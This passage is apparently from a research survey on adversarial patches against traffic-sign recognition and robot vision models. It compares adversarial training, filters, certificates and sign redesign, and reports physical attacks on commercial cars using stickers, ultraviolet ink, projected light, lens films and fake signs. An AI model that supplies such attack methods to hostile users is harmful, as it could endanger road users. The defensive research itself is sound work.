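Adversarial training lowers the average loss over the training images, counting only the patch that the inner search found for each image. A worse patch may exist for any of those images, and the average can be low even if the model handles a few of them badly. How well the model resists anything else has to be tested. PBCAT's detector found most of the people wearing adversarial clothing it had never trained on, but the training objective did not guarantee that.

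A filter works only if it finds the patch, and that depends on the patch's content, which the attacker chooses. A filter therefore works on patches like those it recognises, and most filters in Zheng and colleagues' comparison did worse once the attacker took them into account.

A certificate for an image x with the correct label y is a much stronger statement:

F(x′) = y for every content δ and every permitted mask M

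Here F is the whole defended system, including its masks or votes. Saxena and colleagues allow the attacker one small square, of any colours and in any position. Lyu and colleagues use the same terms for ImageNet, with squares of 1%, 2% and 3%. The attacker's knowledge doesn't appear in the statement because the proof already covers the patch a perfectly informed attacker would choose.

The guarantee covers every permitted patch, but only on images that have a certificate, which are 60.0% of the test images for Saxena and colleagues' best model. The proof requires only that one mask cover everything the attacker changed, so it also applies to a round sticker, or two small ones side by side, if they fit inside the permitted square.

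Redesigning the sign gives no guarantee by itself, because it changes the image but not the attacker's options. But it may help a classifier read partly hidden signs, which would let a certified defence cover more images.

| Defence | Unfamiliar patch content | Attacker who knows the defence | Attack outside the threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Often resists it, no guarantee | Often resists it, no guarantee | Sometimes resists it |
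| Patch removal | Works if the filter finds the patch | Often fails | Little help if there is no distinct patch |
| Certificate | Guaranteed on certified images | Guaranteed on certified images | No guarantee |
| Redesign, with training or a vote | Helped in tests | Helped in Shua and colleagues' tests | Helped against several stickers, otherwise little evidence |

The last column is the hardest to test because nobody can list every attack that a threat model leaves out. Known examples range from extra stickers to a film on the camera lens.

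### Several stickers instead of one

Shua and colleagues attacked a sign classifier trained with Defence against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), using only single rectangles in training. Four squares did more damage than one rectangle of the same total area, at every total area they tried.

The number of stickers is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues' DOA classifier had resisted Eykholt and colleagues' stickers well, even though that attack also used several. Shua and colleagues also found the original sticker attack weak when they left the stickers in the positions published for stop signs. Their stronger version chose new positions for each image, so the attacker gained both from having more stickers and from choosing where to put them.

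A vote among partial views has the same weakness. In *RED*, the vote correctly classified 75% of plain US signs under one rectangular patch covering 10% of the image, and 63% under several patches with the same total area. On plain German signs, accuracy fell from 91% to 83%. Accuracy on the redesigned signs stayed at 99% in both datasets, though some of the paper's attacks look weaker than they could have been.

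Under Levine and Feizi's formula, splitting a patch helps the attacker. In an image 32 pixels wide, with 32 strips that are each 4 pixels wide, one 6 by 6 patch touches 6 + 4 − 1 = 9 strips. Four 3 by 3 patches have the same total area, but when spread across the image they each touch 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 strips, for a total of 24. The attacker then controls three quarters of the votes, so even a unanimous vote can't be certified.

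### Altered signs and things that aren't signs

Some attackers can replace or repaint an entire sign. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) spread small changes over whole traffic signs so that a classifier labelled them as other signs. They altered company logos in the same way to get them classified as traffic signs.

The team then trained a classifier on noisy images of German signs, the usual form of adversarial training at the time, and attacked it digitally. Training cut the attack success rate from 54.34% to 2.53% for altered traffic signs, a factor of about 21, and from 85.71% to 11.42% for altered logos, a factor of between 7 and 8. The training images contained no logos, so the protection seems to have weakened away from the training data, though nearly nine in ten altered logos still failed.

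*DARTS* also describes signs that show different pictures from different angles. A driver might see a 60 speed limit while a camera at another height captures "no passing". In an indoor test of three such signs, the paper's system identified with high confidence whichever picture faced the camera.

No classifier can fix an attack in which the camera's picture shows an ordinary sign. PatchCleanser could even certify the classification, and the certificate would be valid but useless against this attack. Only information from another source, such as a map or a second camera at a different height, could reveal the problem.

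### Ink, light and film

A certificate's threat model limits which pixels an attacker may change, but not how they change them. It may therefore still include an attack that uses an unusual material.

*The Fluorescent Veil* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses fluorescent ink marks on a traffic sign, which show up only when the attacker shines ultraviolet light on them. It reports a success rate of 98.31% in low light, and 96.72% in tests against five popular defences. This is a serious result for any defence that relies on knowing what patches look like. But a certificate treats the glow like any other patch if it stays inside the permitted square in the camera's picture. If the glow spreads across most of the sign, the certificates described here don't apply.

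An attacker can use projected light without touching the sign. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds of light attack from earlier research: infrared spots that cameras detect but people can't see, laser lines, artificial shadows and projected graffiti. Maintenance staff can find and remove a sticker, but a light leaves no evidence once the attacker switches it off.

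Cao and colleagues object that each earlier countermeasure is tailored to a particular attack. A camera filter, for example, can block infrared but not a shadow. Retraining the classifier on light patterns requires knowing the patterns first, and a car's owner may have no way to retrain it.

SafeSign repairs the image of a road sign before recognition. One network generates many kinds of contaminated sign as training examples. A second network learns to restore the original by combining several views that the car captures as it approaches, giving more weight to the more useful ones. In tests with three recognition models and four kinds of light, accuracy rose by 54.8%, which the paper proposing SafeSign calls an average in one place and a maximum in another.

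Cao and colleagues call SafeSign universal because it doesn't need to know the attack in advance. But it still learns from the contaminated signs that the first network produces, so its claim is the same as that of other filters, though based on a wider range of examples. The four attacks also came from earlier work, and a light pattern optimised against SafeSign itself would be a harder test.

A film on the camera lens is further from the usual threat model. In 2021, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, in *The Translucent Patch*, designed a translucent lens sticker to hide stop signs from a detector without hiding other objects. It stopped the detector from finding 42.27% of stop signs but still let it find nearly 80% of other objects. One sticker affects every stop sign the camera sees. The attacker never touches a sign but does need access to the camera, which Zolfi and colleagues suggest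 he might get through the supply chain.

The team also put plain coloured films on the front camera of a Tesla Model X, with no optimisation. With a cyan film, the car's display showed a red traffic light as green. With a red film, the car missed a stop sign.

A film like this can tint pixels all over the picture, so a mask or strip may not give a clean view. It could also be a particular problem for redesigned signs, though this is an inference rather than a test result. Shua and colleagues' new signs get most of their robustness from the colours of their symbols, and a tinted lens or coloured lamp changes colours but not shapes. Training on tinted pictures might solve much of this problem, because a film shifts all the colours in the same direction and the signs could still differ from one another.

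### The price of a wider certificate

Defenders choose the threat model that a certificate covers, so they can respond to the evidence on multiple stickers by computing certificates for more patches, or larger ones. But fewer images can then be certified, and accuracy on ordinary images often drops.

Jacob and colleagues tested their defence on everyday photographs containing several kinds of object. As they raised the patch size it had to withstand, AP on unattacked photographs fell from 85.7% to 70.0%. Certified AP held up reasonably well for patches of up to 2% of the image and began to decline at about 8%. At 32%, the largest size, it was close to zero, so the defence made recognition of ordinary scenes worse and guaranteed almost nothing against an attack.

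A weaker guarantee can reduce the drawbacks of certification. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) presents a method for proving that the correct label stays among the classifier's k highest-scoring labels. For one picture, with 1,000 possible labels, the method certified the correct label in first place against a patch 16 pixels wide, in the top 4 against 48 pixels and in the top 11 against 80 pixels. At 80 pixels, two rival methods could certify it only in the top 1,000, which is true of every label. A shortlist of four speed limits isn't enough for a car to drive by, but it could be useful if the car's map rules out the three wrong ones.

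Certification also gets harder as the number of patches grows. Zhou and colleagues point out that PatchCleanser's rule depends on knowing that number beforehand. For one patch, the classifier must be right under every pair of masks, and for two patches, under every set of four. By the same reasoning, Shua and colleagues' four squares would require the right answer under every set of eight. There are about 30 million ways to choose eight masks from 36, compared with 630 pairs. Even with unlimited computing time, few signs would be readable under all of those sets.

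### How a redesign could enlarge the certificate

If certificates fail because a partly hidden sign is hard to read, making its parts easier to read should help. *RED* reports no certified accuracy, but its numbers allow a rough estimate.

With 13% of the image visible, the classifier correctly labelled 50% of plain US signs and 96% of those with a 3 by 3 grid. Suppose these figures describe single strips, each 4 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image. Saxena and colleagues use a patch 5 pixels wide for their small network. To certify an image against a patch of that size, the correct label must lead by more than 16 votes, so an image can fail certification only if the classifier misreads at least 8 strips.

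On the redesigned signs, the classifier misreads 4% of strips, or an average of 1.28 per image. At most 16% of images can have 8 or more misread strips, since a larger share would push the average above 1.28, so at least 84% of images would have a certificate. On the plain signs, the average is 16 misread strips per image, which is too high for the same calculation to guarantee a certificate for any image.

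For German signs with the 3 by 3 grid, strips 7 pixels wide and the published accuracy of 98% at 20% visibility, the same steps give at least 87%. Saxena and colleagues certified 60.0% of ordinary German signs against a patch covering the same share of the image. The comparison is loose because the first figure is calculated and the second is measured, and because the grid signs in these figures are digital. The published accuracies might also describe whole votes instead of single strips, which would invalidate the estimate. But the calculation shows how a redesign with no guarantee of its own could strengthen another defence's guarantee, and counting the actual votes would take very little extra work.

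### Could a copied scrap look like a sign?

*RED* aims for a design in which "each small area contains discriminative class information", which could also make false signs easier to produce. If a few coloured squares are enough to identify a stop sign, someone could copy them onto a wall or the back of a van. This concern is based on reasoning, not an experiment.

A system that recognises a sign from a fraction of its area, whatever fills the rest of the picture, will also report that sign when a forger prints only that fraction. This is because a picture of the printed fragment can be identical to a picture of a real sign that is partly covered. A designer therefore has to balance tolerating hidden parts against rejecting fragments.

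How bad this is depends on the rest of the system. A sign classifier has to give some label to any picture, so it normally relies on a detector to find the signs first. A scrap on a wall may never reach the classifier if the detector looks for a sign's outline, but if the detector crops tightly around anything colourful, the scrap could fill the picture and easily decide the vote. Even a small scrap might decide it if the other strips show bare wall and their votes are spread among many labels.

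Existing systems can detect signs that aren't there. Sitawarin and colleagues printed altered logos and round discs with optimised patterns, mounted them on a pole and drove towards them at about 16 kilometres per hour. Their system looked for circles, classified them and discarded uncertain results. In the frames where it detected something, it classified the discs as the attacker's chosen traffic sign 96.51% of the time and the logos 52.50% of the time. They tested only two examples of each, and the classifier had no defence. The discs were round and as large as real signs, so an outline check alone would not have stopped them.

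Forgers can also print a complete fake sign in the current design. With the grid, however, a scrap might work without looking like a sign to people, so nobody would think to report or remove it. A matching pattern might also appear by accident, in a tiled wall or an advertisement. The risk seems smaller for Shua and colleagues' signs, which keep their usual shapes and red borders and put the new colours in the symbol.

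The certificates discussed so far don't cover invented objects, because they apply only to pictures that contain a sign with a correct label. ObjectSeeker's guarantee for detectors doesn't cover invented objects either.

In principle, a defence could avoid this problem by treating "no sign" as one more class. If a patch can cover at most a tenth of a sign's grid, the attacker can hide at most a tenth of a real sign or forge at most a tenth of a false one. A system that reports a sign only when more than half of the squares match would neither miss the real sign nor report the false one, as long as ordinary scenery rarely matches more than a few squares. *RED*'s training has no such threshold. It rewards the right label on each small view separately and includes no examples without a sign.

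## How the defences are tested, from pasted pixels to real cars

Experimenters can test a defence more realistically than by pasting patches onto stored pictures, but each gain in realism leaves them with fewer examples, less control or less knowledge of the system.

| Test | What it does well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted onto a picture | Thousands of examples, and attacks built against the defence | Printing, light and the true angle of the surface |
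| Patch rendered to match the sign's pose and light | The same, on more realistic pictures | Printing and the rest of the car |
| Driving simulator | Exact repetition under chosen conditions | Real materials and real cameras |
| Printed patch, photographed | Real ink, light and lenses | Large samples and, usually, the rest of the car |
| Complete vehicle | The behaviour that matters | Access to the model, and more than a few runs |

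An adaptive attack needs the system's gradients and thousands of attempts. Both are easy to get when patches are pasted into images digitally but nearly impossible to get with a production car, so the most realistic tests tend to use the weakest attacks.

### Pasted and rendered patches

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured how misleading tests with digitally pasted patches can be. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, and took about 305 pictures of each object from different positions. They then pasted a digital copy of each patch into a computer reconstruction of the same views, scaling and tilting it to fit. The printed patches fooled the classifier in 45.3% of views and the pasted ones in 51.7%.

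The two averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Within a metre of the object and at angles above 45 degrees, the printed patches worked 0.2% of the time and the pasted ones 59.9%. Beyond three metres and almost head-on, the printed patches worked 24.7% of the time and the pasted ones 13.9%.

Yuan and Zhang propose attaching the patch to the object's surface in the 3D reconstruction. This gave an overall success rate of 46.0% and corrected the error at close range and steep angles. But beyond three metres, where cars read most road signs, it gave 42.2% for almost head-on views, which is further from the true rate of 24.7% than simple pasting was.

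Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *REAP*, a benchmark presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2023, started from photographs of real streets. They labelled 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 pictures and worked out how a sticker would look on each. Four reference points on a sign give its tilt and perspective. For the light, the program compares the sign's pixel values with those of a standard drawing of the same sign and changes every patch colour P to

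αP + β

where α adjusts the contrast and β the brightness. A sticker on a sign in shadow therefore comes out dim. To check the method, the team photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch. The rendered colours were off by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. This check covered the patch's colours and corners, so it doesn't establish that rendered and printed patches fool a detector equally often.

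The team then compared these pictures with the kind of test earlier papers used, which puts a standard drawing of a sign on a random background. The attacker knew the detector and made one patch per type of sign. An attack succeeded if the detector found the sign without the patch but missed or mislabelled it with the patch. The table gives success rates for a 10-inch square patch, on a simplified version of the benchmark that groups signs by shape and size.

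| Detector | Ordinary, drawn signs | Ordinary, real signs | Adversarially trained, drawn signs | Adversarially trained, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 22.6% | 0.1% |

The attacks looked much stronger on drawn signs than on real ones, and the defence looked weaker. For YOLOF, adversarial training cut the attack success rate by about a sixth on drawn signs and by two thirds on real ones. Much of the difference comes from lighting. When the team left out the lighting adjustment, attack success rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

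Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are a smaller threat than researchers had believed, but that conclusion depends on the patch's size. Two 10-by-20-inch stickers, roughly the area that Eykholt and colleagues used, fooled the ordinary detectors on 82% to 86% of signs, the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN on 53.6% and the adversarially trained YOLOF on 64.3%.

The near-perfect result for DINO calls for some caution because the team suspects that the detector overfitted to some patches, as Lee and colleagues' detector may have done. On the full benchmark of 100 sign classes, the trained DINO missed 9.4% of plain signs but only 1.8% of those with a small patch. Making a separate patch for each individual sign raised the attack's success rate to 2.7% against the trained DINO and 28.2% against the trained YOLOF. The team calls its conclusion about adversarial training tentative. The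 benchmark paper doesn't test filters or certified defences.

### Simulators

Two attacks photographed outdoors rarely get the same light, because the sun moves while the experimenter changes the sticker. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The benchmark keeps the camera position, weather and sun exactly the same for every attack and changes only the target's surface. It covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors, with more than 8,000 evaluations.

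It also includes objects with no pattern and objects with random noise as controls. Attack success is

1 − M_attack / M_clean

where M is a detection score such as recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. If recall falls from 90% to 60%, for example, the attack success is one third.

The benchmark is only a starting point for comparing sign defences. Three of its listed attacks target traffic signs, and the rest target vehicles and people. Its 48 detectors are standard models without patch defences. However, Lian and colleagues load each attack into the simulator as a surface texture, so someone could load a redesigned sign the same way and test it beside the current sign in the same sunlight.

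Experimenters using a simulator can choose conditions that suit the attack. Zhu and colleagues put their patches on trucks in CARLA because the patches have regular shapes and suit flat surfaces. Researchers have paid less attention to defences than to attacks in simulation. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2025 case study, notes that researchers have seldom studied attack and defence together in a realistic driving simulator.

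*MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that runs driving software first in a simulated world, then on the hardware a car would use, and finally in a physical vehicle that responds to simulated events. Testers can then find the stage at which an attack stops working.

### Printed patches in ordinary places

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) released *APRICOT*, which they believe was the first public set of photographs of printed patches in everyday scenes. Twenty volunteers used their phones to take 1,011 pictures of 60 patches in public places. Each patch was about 10 inches across and was meant to make a detector report something that wasn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase.

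The team tested the same patches digitally and in the photographs. Digital patches tested on the detector they were made for produced the intended false object 50% of the time on Faster R-CNN, 23% on SSD and 39% on RetinaNet. In the photographs, the rates were 17%, 6% and 3%. Printing and photography can't explain the whole drop, because the printed patches also covered less of the picture, usually about 2%, compared with 5% to 25% for the digital ones.

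False detections of any kind were more common. Faster R-CNN made them on 38% of the photographed patches. In the digital tests, square patches were often detected as kites and round ones as doughnuts, so part of this effect comes from the patch's outline, and a plain piece of card might have caused some of the same errors.

Later researchers reused the photographs to test filters. For *Segment and Complete*, three people traced the exact outline of every patch so that others could measure how well a filter finds it. But the patches date from 2019 and target three detectors of that time, not the filters, so an adaptive test would require designing, printing and photographing new patches.

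### From missed frames to missed stops

A detector can miss a sign in many frames without changing what the car does. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) distinguishes model-level tests, which measure only the detector's output, from system-level tests, which measure the car's behaviour. In its experiments, pedestrians in a simulator wear adversarial T-shirts. The model-level test is whether the detector reports a stop sign, and the system-level test is whether the car comes to a complete stop.

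The two kinds of test can give opposite impressions. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed stop signs with published attacks on them and filmed each one at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often a detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges, then fed those rates into a simulated car with software for tracking, planning and braking. They tried five pairs of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each speed. The car never ran the stop sign, although the best attack had an average success rate of 71.2%.

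The attacks were strong at distances where they had little effect on whether a car could stop in time. One of them cut YOLOv3's detection rate at 20 to 25 metres from 80.1% to 38.2%, but at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to brake, so the tracking software picked up the sign early enough.

The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It is the average share of frames in which YOLOv2 missed the sign, and YOLOv2 couldn't find an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. The same calculation for the unaltered sign gives about 66%, so the attack added only about five percentage points. Yuan and Zhang correct for this by subtracting the failure rate without a patch from the failure rate with one.

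Despite these results, tracking and braking software doesn't necessarily make a car safe. Wang, Luo and colleagues later designed an attack around the sizes at which a sign appears to an approaching car and the distance the car needs to stop. The attack raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70 percentage points.

More recent work also measures how the car drives, in simulators or on recorded drives. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests planners, programs that turn camera pictures directly into a path for the car. On one recorded drive, an optimised patch raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3%. A random texture scored a 100% attack success rate on one planner but changed no planner's collision rate, so the attack success rate alone can make a harmless pattern look dangerous.

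*Beyond Crash* (2026) tests an attack on a car's whole journey. The attacker drives in front of the victim's car and displays a series of patches meant to lead it to a destination the attacker has picked. In simulation, this worked on 34 of 39 routes.

A car can misread signs and still get a high driving score. *AD$^2$* (2026) uses a common score that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, and running a stop sign multiplies it by 0.8. A car that finishes its route but runs one stop sign would score 80 out of 100. The listed offences don't include speeding, so a car that misread a speed limit of 30 as 80 might lose no points unless it crashed.

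### Cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. Two later attack papers each tested one car model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, tested four 2023 and 2024 models from best-selling US brands.

The team reproduced three published attacks that hide signs. Because the cars' own software is secret, they made two versions of each attack, one for each of two public detectors. Two of the cars read stop signs and three read speed limits, with one car doing both, so there were 30 combinations of attack version and sign-reading function. The team drove past each printed sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, where no map would list a sign and the cars had to rely on their cameras.

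The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. It worked every time in the other two, both of which tested the same car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% when they transferred attacks between academic models. Three runs give little evidence about any single combination, since an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three. The overall rate is better supported, but it applies only to attackers who don't know the car's software.

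The team also found that three of the four cars tested kept a sign in memory after it was hidden. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. A stored speed limit appeared on the display after the car passed the spot, while a stored stop sign stayed on the display until the car passed it.

Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose the car has m separate chances to read a sign as it approaches, and the attack succeeds at each with probability x. To hide a real sign, the attacker must succeed every time, while a false sign has to fool the car only once:

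chance of hiding a sign = xᵐ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

When x is 0.5 and m is 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and fakes one 97% of the time. Averaging over frames would give 50% in both cases.

The team applied a version of this formula, in which x varies with distance, to tests with printed stop signs and attackers who knew the detector. The success rates of the three hiding attacks fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. The formula treats the chances as independent, which is doubtful, because a sticker that works in one view probably also works in the next. The true success rates may therefore be higher for hiding and lower for faking.

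Memory also can't explain all of the cars' results. The one car without sign memory resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the one car that the attacks fooled had it. The cars' detectors may differ too much from the public ones.

When a car remembers the signs it has detected, a defence against a sticker that hides a sign needs to work only long enough for the car to detect the sign once, while a defence against a false sign has to work throughout the approach. For stickers that turn one sign into another, which Shua and colleagues and *RED* tested, which errors matter depends on whether the car keeps its first reading or replaces it with a later one. The NDSS team didn't test those attacks.

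In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers tested two commercial systems by driving each car past an adversarial sign ten times per scenario, clearing its memory between runs. The cars displayed a false "5 km/h" or "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs overall. This is compatible with the earlier 6.67% because the older attacks hid signs, while this one fakes them, which memory makes easier.

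Neither study tested a patch defence. Outside researchers can't retrain the software in a rented car, so vehicle tests have measured only how well attacks work.

### What a certificate covers as the car approaches

A sticker keeps its size in inches, but a certificate limits its size in pixels or as a share of the picture. For a simple camera,

width in pixels = F × real width / distance

where F is the focal length measured in pixels. Take F as 2,000, a stop sign 36 inches wide, a 10-inch square sticker and a certificate for patches up to 32 pixels wide in the full camera picture. The sign, sticker and camera position are invented for the example, but both sizes appear in Hingun and colleagues' benchmark.

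| Distance | Width of sign | Width of sticker | Within the 32-pixel limit? | Share of the sign's width that 32 pixels cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 37 pixels | 10 pixels | Yes | 87% |
| 25 m | 73 pixels | 20 pixels | Yes | 44% |
| 16 m | 114 pixels | 32 pixels | Barely | 28% |
| 10 m | 183 pixels | 51 pixels | No | 17% |

A certificate that covers patches up to a fixed number of pixels works poorly at both long and short range. At 50 metres, a patch of that size would hide nearly the whole sign, so hardly any sign could be certified. At 10 metres, the sign is large and easy to read, but the sticker covers more pixels than the certificate allows.

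Sign classifiers largely avoid this problem because they receive a crop of the sign, resized to a standard width. The sticker and the sign grow together, so the sticker's share of the crop stays about the same. The certificate can then be restated in inches. Saxena and colleagues' smaller network uses images 32 pixels wide, and its certificate covers a patch 5 pixels wide. If the crop fits a 36-inch sign exactly, each pixel spans 1.125 inches and the patch spans about 5.6 inches.

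The safe size is a little smaller, because a sticker exactly 5 pixels wide touches 6 columns if it doesn't line up with the pixel grid, and one altered column outside the permitted square breaks the proof. Ignoring blur, a sticker up to 4.5 inches wide never touches more than 5 columns. On a 24-inch sign, the same certificate covers a sticker only 3 inches wide.

The smallest sticker in *REAP* is 10 inches wide, so this certificate wouldn't cover it on a 36-inch sign at any distance. Covering it would require raising the limit to a width of 10 pixels, which is four times the area. Fewer signs would then be certified, unless a redesign made them easier to recognise when partly masked.

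### Testing a sign that doesn't exist yet

Researchers can test a new filter or training method on thousands of existing photographs, but none of those photographs show a newly designed sign. Shua and colleagues tested their sign designs on synthetic pictures instead, and Yang printed eight of the *RED* designs.

The gap between drawn and real signs in Hingun and colleagues' results suggests that synthetic tests can mislead. Shua and colleagues compared old and new designs in the same kind of picture, so their comparison is fair, but the gain from redesign could be different outdoors. If real light weakens patches as much as it did in Hingun and colleagues' benchmark, adversarial training alone might protect the present signs better than the synthetic pictures suggest, leaving fewer errors for a redesign to prevent. This is a guess, since one team tested classifiers and the other tested detectors.

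New sign designs could be tested on existing photographs, which would be cheaper than putting up new signs. The program behind *REAP* already has the position, tilt and lighting of 14,651 real signs, so it could cover each one with a new design instead of a sticker. For a fair test, it should also cover them with a clean drawing of the present design, so that both designs are renderings. The test would still leave out fading, dirt and reflective sheeting.

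Researchers can't test a redesign on cars already on sale either, because a manufacturer would first have to train a classifier on the new signs. Researchers must also test the new signs on people, as Shua and colleagues did online, which isn't necessary for a filter or a retrained model.

Researchers could make the two approaches comparable by reporting at least the following:

1. **Four results from one set of scenes.** These are the present sign and the new sign, each with an ordinary model and with a defended one. All the models must train on the signs they will read. Without all four, nobody can tell how much the redesign adds to the defence.
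2. **The patch in inches.** The report gives the size of the sign, the number of stickers and where they may go. If there is a certificate, it gives the largest sticker the certificate covers on that sign.
3. **A new attack on each of the four systems.** The attacker knows the sign, the model and any filter or vote. A plain patch of the same size and a sign with no patch serve as controls.
4. **Errors by distance and angle.** The report counts hidden, false and misread signs separately, and gives the share of whole approaches in which the car ends up with the wrong sign.
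5. **A printed sample.** The team prints the old signs, the new signs and the patches on the same materials, photographs them in the same places, and checks how well the digital results predicted the outcome.
6. **Recognition by people.** Drivers see the old and new signs briefly, at realistic distances and in poor light, and the sample includes colour-blind drivers and people who haven't just studied a legend.

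## Which objects can be redesigned, and by whom

Even a new sign that did well in all these tests would need someone with the authority to put it on the road. A manufacturer can retrain a model or add a filter without anyone else's permission, but a redesign depends on who decides what the object looks like, how quickly the old versions are replaced and whether people can still read the new one.

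| Object | Who decides its appearance | When a new design could replace it | Who else reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign | Public authorities | As old signs wear out | Every road user |
| Licence plate | The office that issues plates | When a vehicle gets new plates | Police and witnesses |
| Warehouse marker, landing pad | Its owner | Whenever the owner likes | Mostly the owner's machines |
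| Pedestrian, animal, other people's property | Nobody on the defender's side | Never | Not applicable |

Redesign is easiest when one owner controls both the object and the model. A drone operator can repaint a landing pad and retrain the drone in the same week, so the drone never has to recognize both the old and new designs. The operator can also keep strangers away, so the pad may need less protection than a road sign does.

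Shua and colleagues describe their method as "not yet ready for real-world deployment". They suggest licence plates as another use, because economics and policy may limit changes to plates less than changes to signs. A plate standard can specify the font, spacing and colours.

The issuing office also chooses the characters, so it could build in error correction, although nobody in this literature has tested that. Suppose a plate has seven characters from an alphabet of 32. A Reed–Solomon code, which is a standard error-correcting code, could use two of the seven as check characters, so any two valid plates would differ in at least three places. A camera could then correct any single character that a sticker changed. The other five characters allow about 33.5 million plates, and a country with more vehicles could add an eighth character.

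Yang acknowledges in *RED* that redesign requires being able to edit the object, which may not be feasible for pedestrians, wild animals or plants. An employer could give warehouse workers patterned vests, but a car must also detect people who aren't wearing them.

### Changing a sign standard

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals sets common shapes, colours and symbols for its member countries. Any member can propose an amendment, but an amendment doesn't bind a member that rejects it. Cars that cross a border could therefore encounter the new design on one side and the old design on the other.

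In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration sets the rules for traffic signs in its *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* and revises them after public comment. States generally have two years to adopt a new edition. The 2023 edition has a part on automated vehicles, so machine reading is already considered in the standard. But a stop sign with a coloured grid instead of a red background would break the current rules in both systems.

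### Years with old and new signs

US road agencies can usually leave an existing sign in place until it wears out, unless the manual sets a date for replacing it. Cars would therefore have to read both the old and new designs for years.

Suppose an authority replaces a tenth of its signs each year, and one model reads each design under patch attack as accurately as Shua and colleagues' separate models did, with 67.53% correct on the old signs and 83.86% on the new ones. After five years, half the signs would be new and average robust accuracy would be about 76%. But an attacker who can choose any sign will choose an old one, and those are as vulnerable as before. The authority could reduce this risk by first replacing the signs where a misreading would be most dangerous.

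The old signs also limit what the model can learn. As long as plain signs are valid, it can't treat a missing grid as evidence of tampering. It must still tell an old 30 from an old 80 by the digits alone, so any patch that makes those two signs look identical still works.

Shua and colleagues tested partly redesigned standards, gradually increasing the number of new signs up to seven. But each class had only one design at a time, so no model had to learn both an old and a new version of the same sign. Testing that case would only require mixing their two sets of pictures.

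### Colour-blind drivers

About one in twelve men of northern European descent have red–green colour blindness. They can still rely on the symbol if it stands out clearly, so contrast in brightness may matter more than hue, for them and for everyone else.

Web accessibility guidelines measure this contrast as

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guidelines ask for a ratio of at least 3 for graphics. Black on white scores 21, blue 8.6, red 4.0 and magenta 3.1. Green scores only 1.4, cyan 1.3 and yellow 1.1.

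Shua and colleagues' optimisation pushed symbols towards these seven colours, three of which would be hard to see on a white background. After each update, the program could darken any colour that falls below the contrast limit. It would then have fewer colours for separating the classes, and nobody has measured how much this would reduce robustness. *RED*'s grids have a similar problem, because a black digit over a pure blue square has a contrast ratio of only 2.4.

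### One design for every manufacturer

A sign standard has to work for every manufacturer's model. Each manufacturer could train its model on the new signs, but one design still might not suit every model.

Shua and colleagues trained new models on their finished signs. They ran the optimisation again to design separate signs for MobileNet and VGG, so they didn't try one design on different architectures.

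The same extreme colours did much worse when assigned at random than when optimised, so the assignment matters. If the best assignment depends on the network, a standard might favour the manufacturer whose network the authority used to design it. To test this, someone could train a MobileNet on the signs designed for the ResNet, and a ResNet on the signs designed for the MobileNet. Five runs of each, at about eight hours per run, would take a little over three days on one graphics processor. An authority could also optimise the colours on several networks together, as Si and colleagues did with their patches for two detectors.

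### Robots among objects that nobody can standardise

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, usually of a robot arm. In a home, the arm works among objects that no authority designs, so the defender can do little except change the model. Most of the tests below use OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, and LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks. One group, LIBERO-Long, has longer tasks with several stages.

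Attackers need less and less access to the robot's model. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) need only the model's encoders, which turn images and words into internal features (*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*). Their patch changes the image's features and how well they match the instruction. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) make a patch from only the first part of a robot's movement and leave it in place for the rest (*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*). One version of the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) only involves sending the model images and instructions and observing the movements it predicts.

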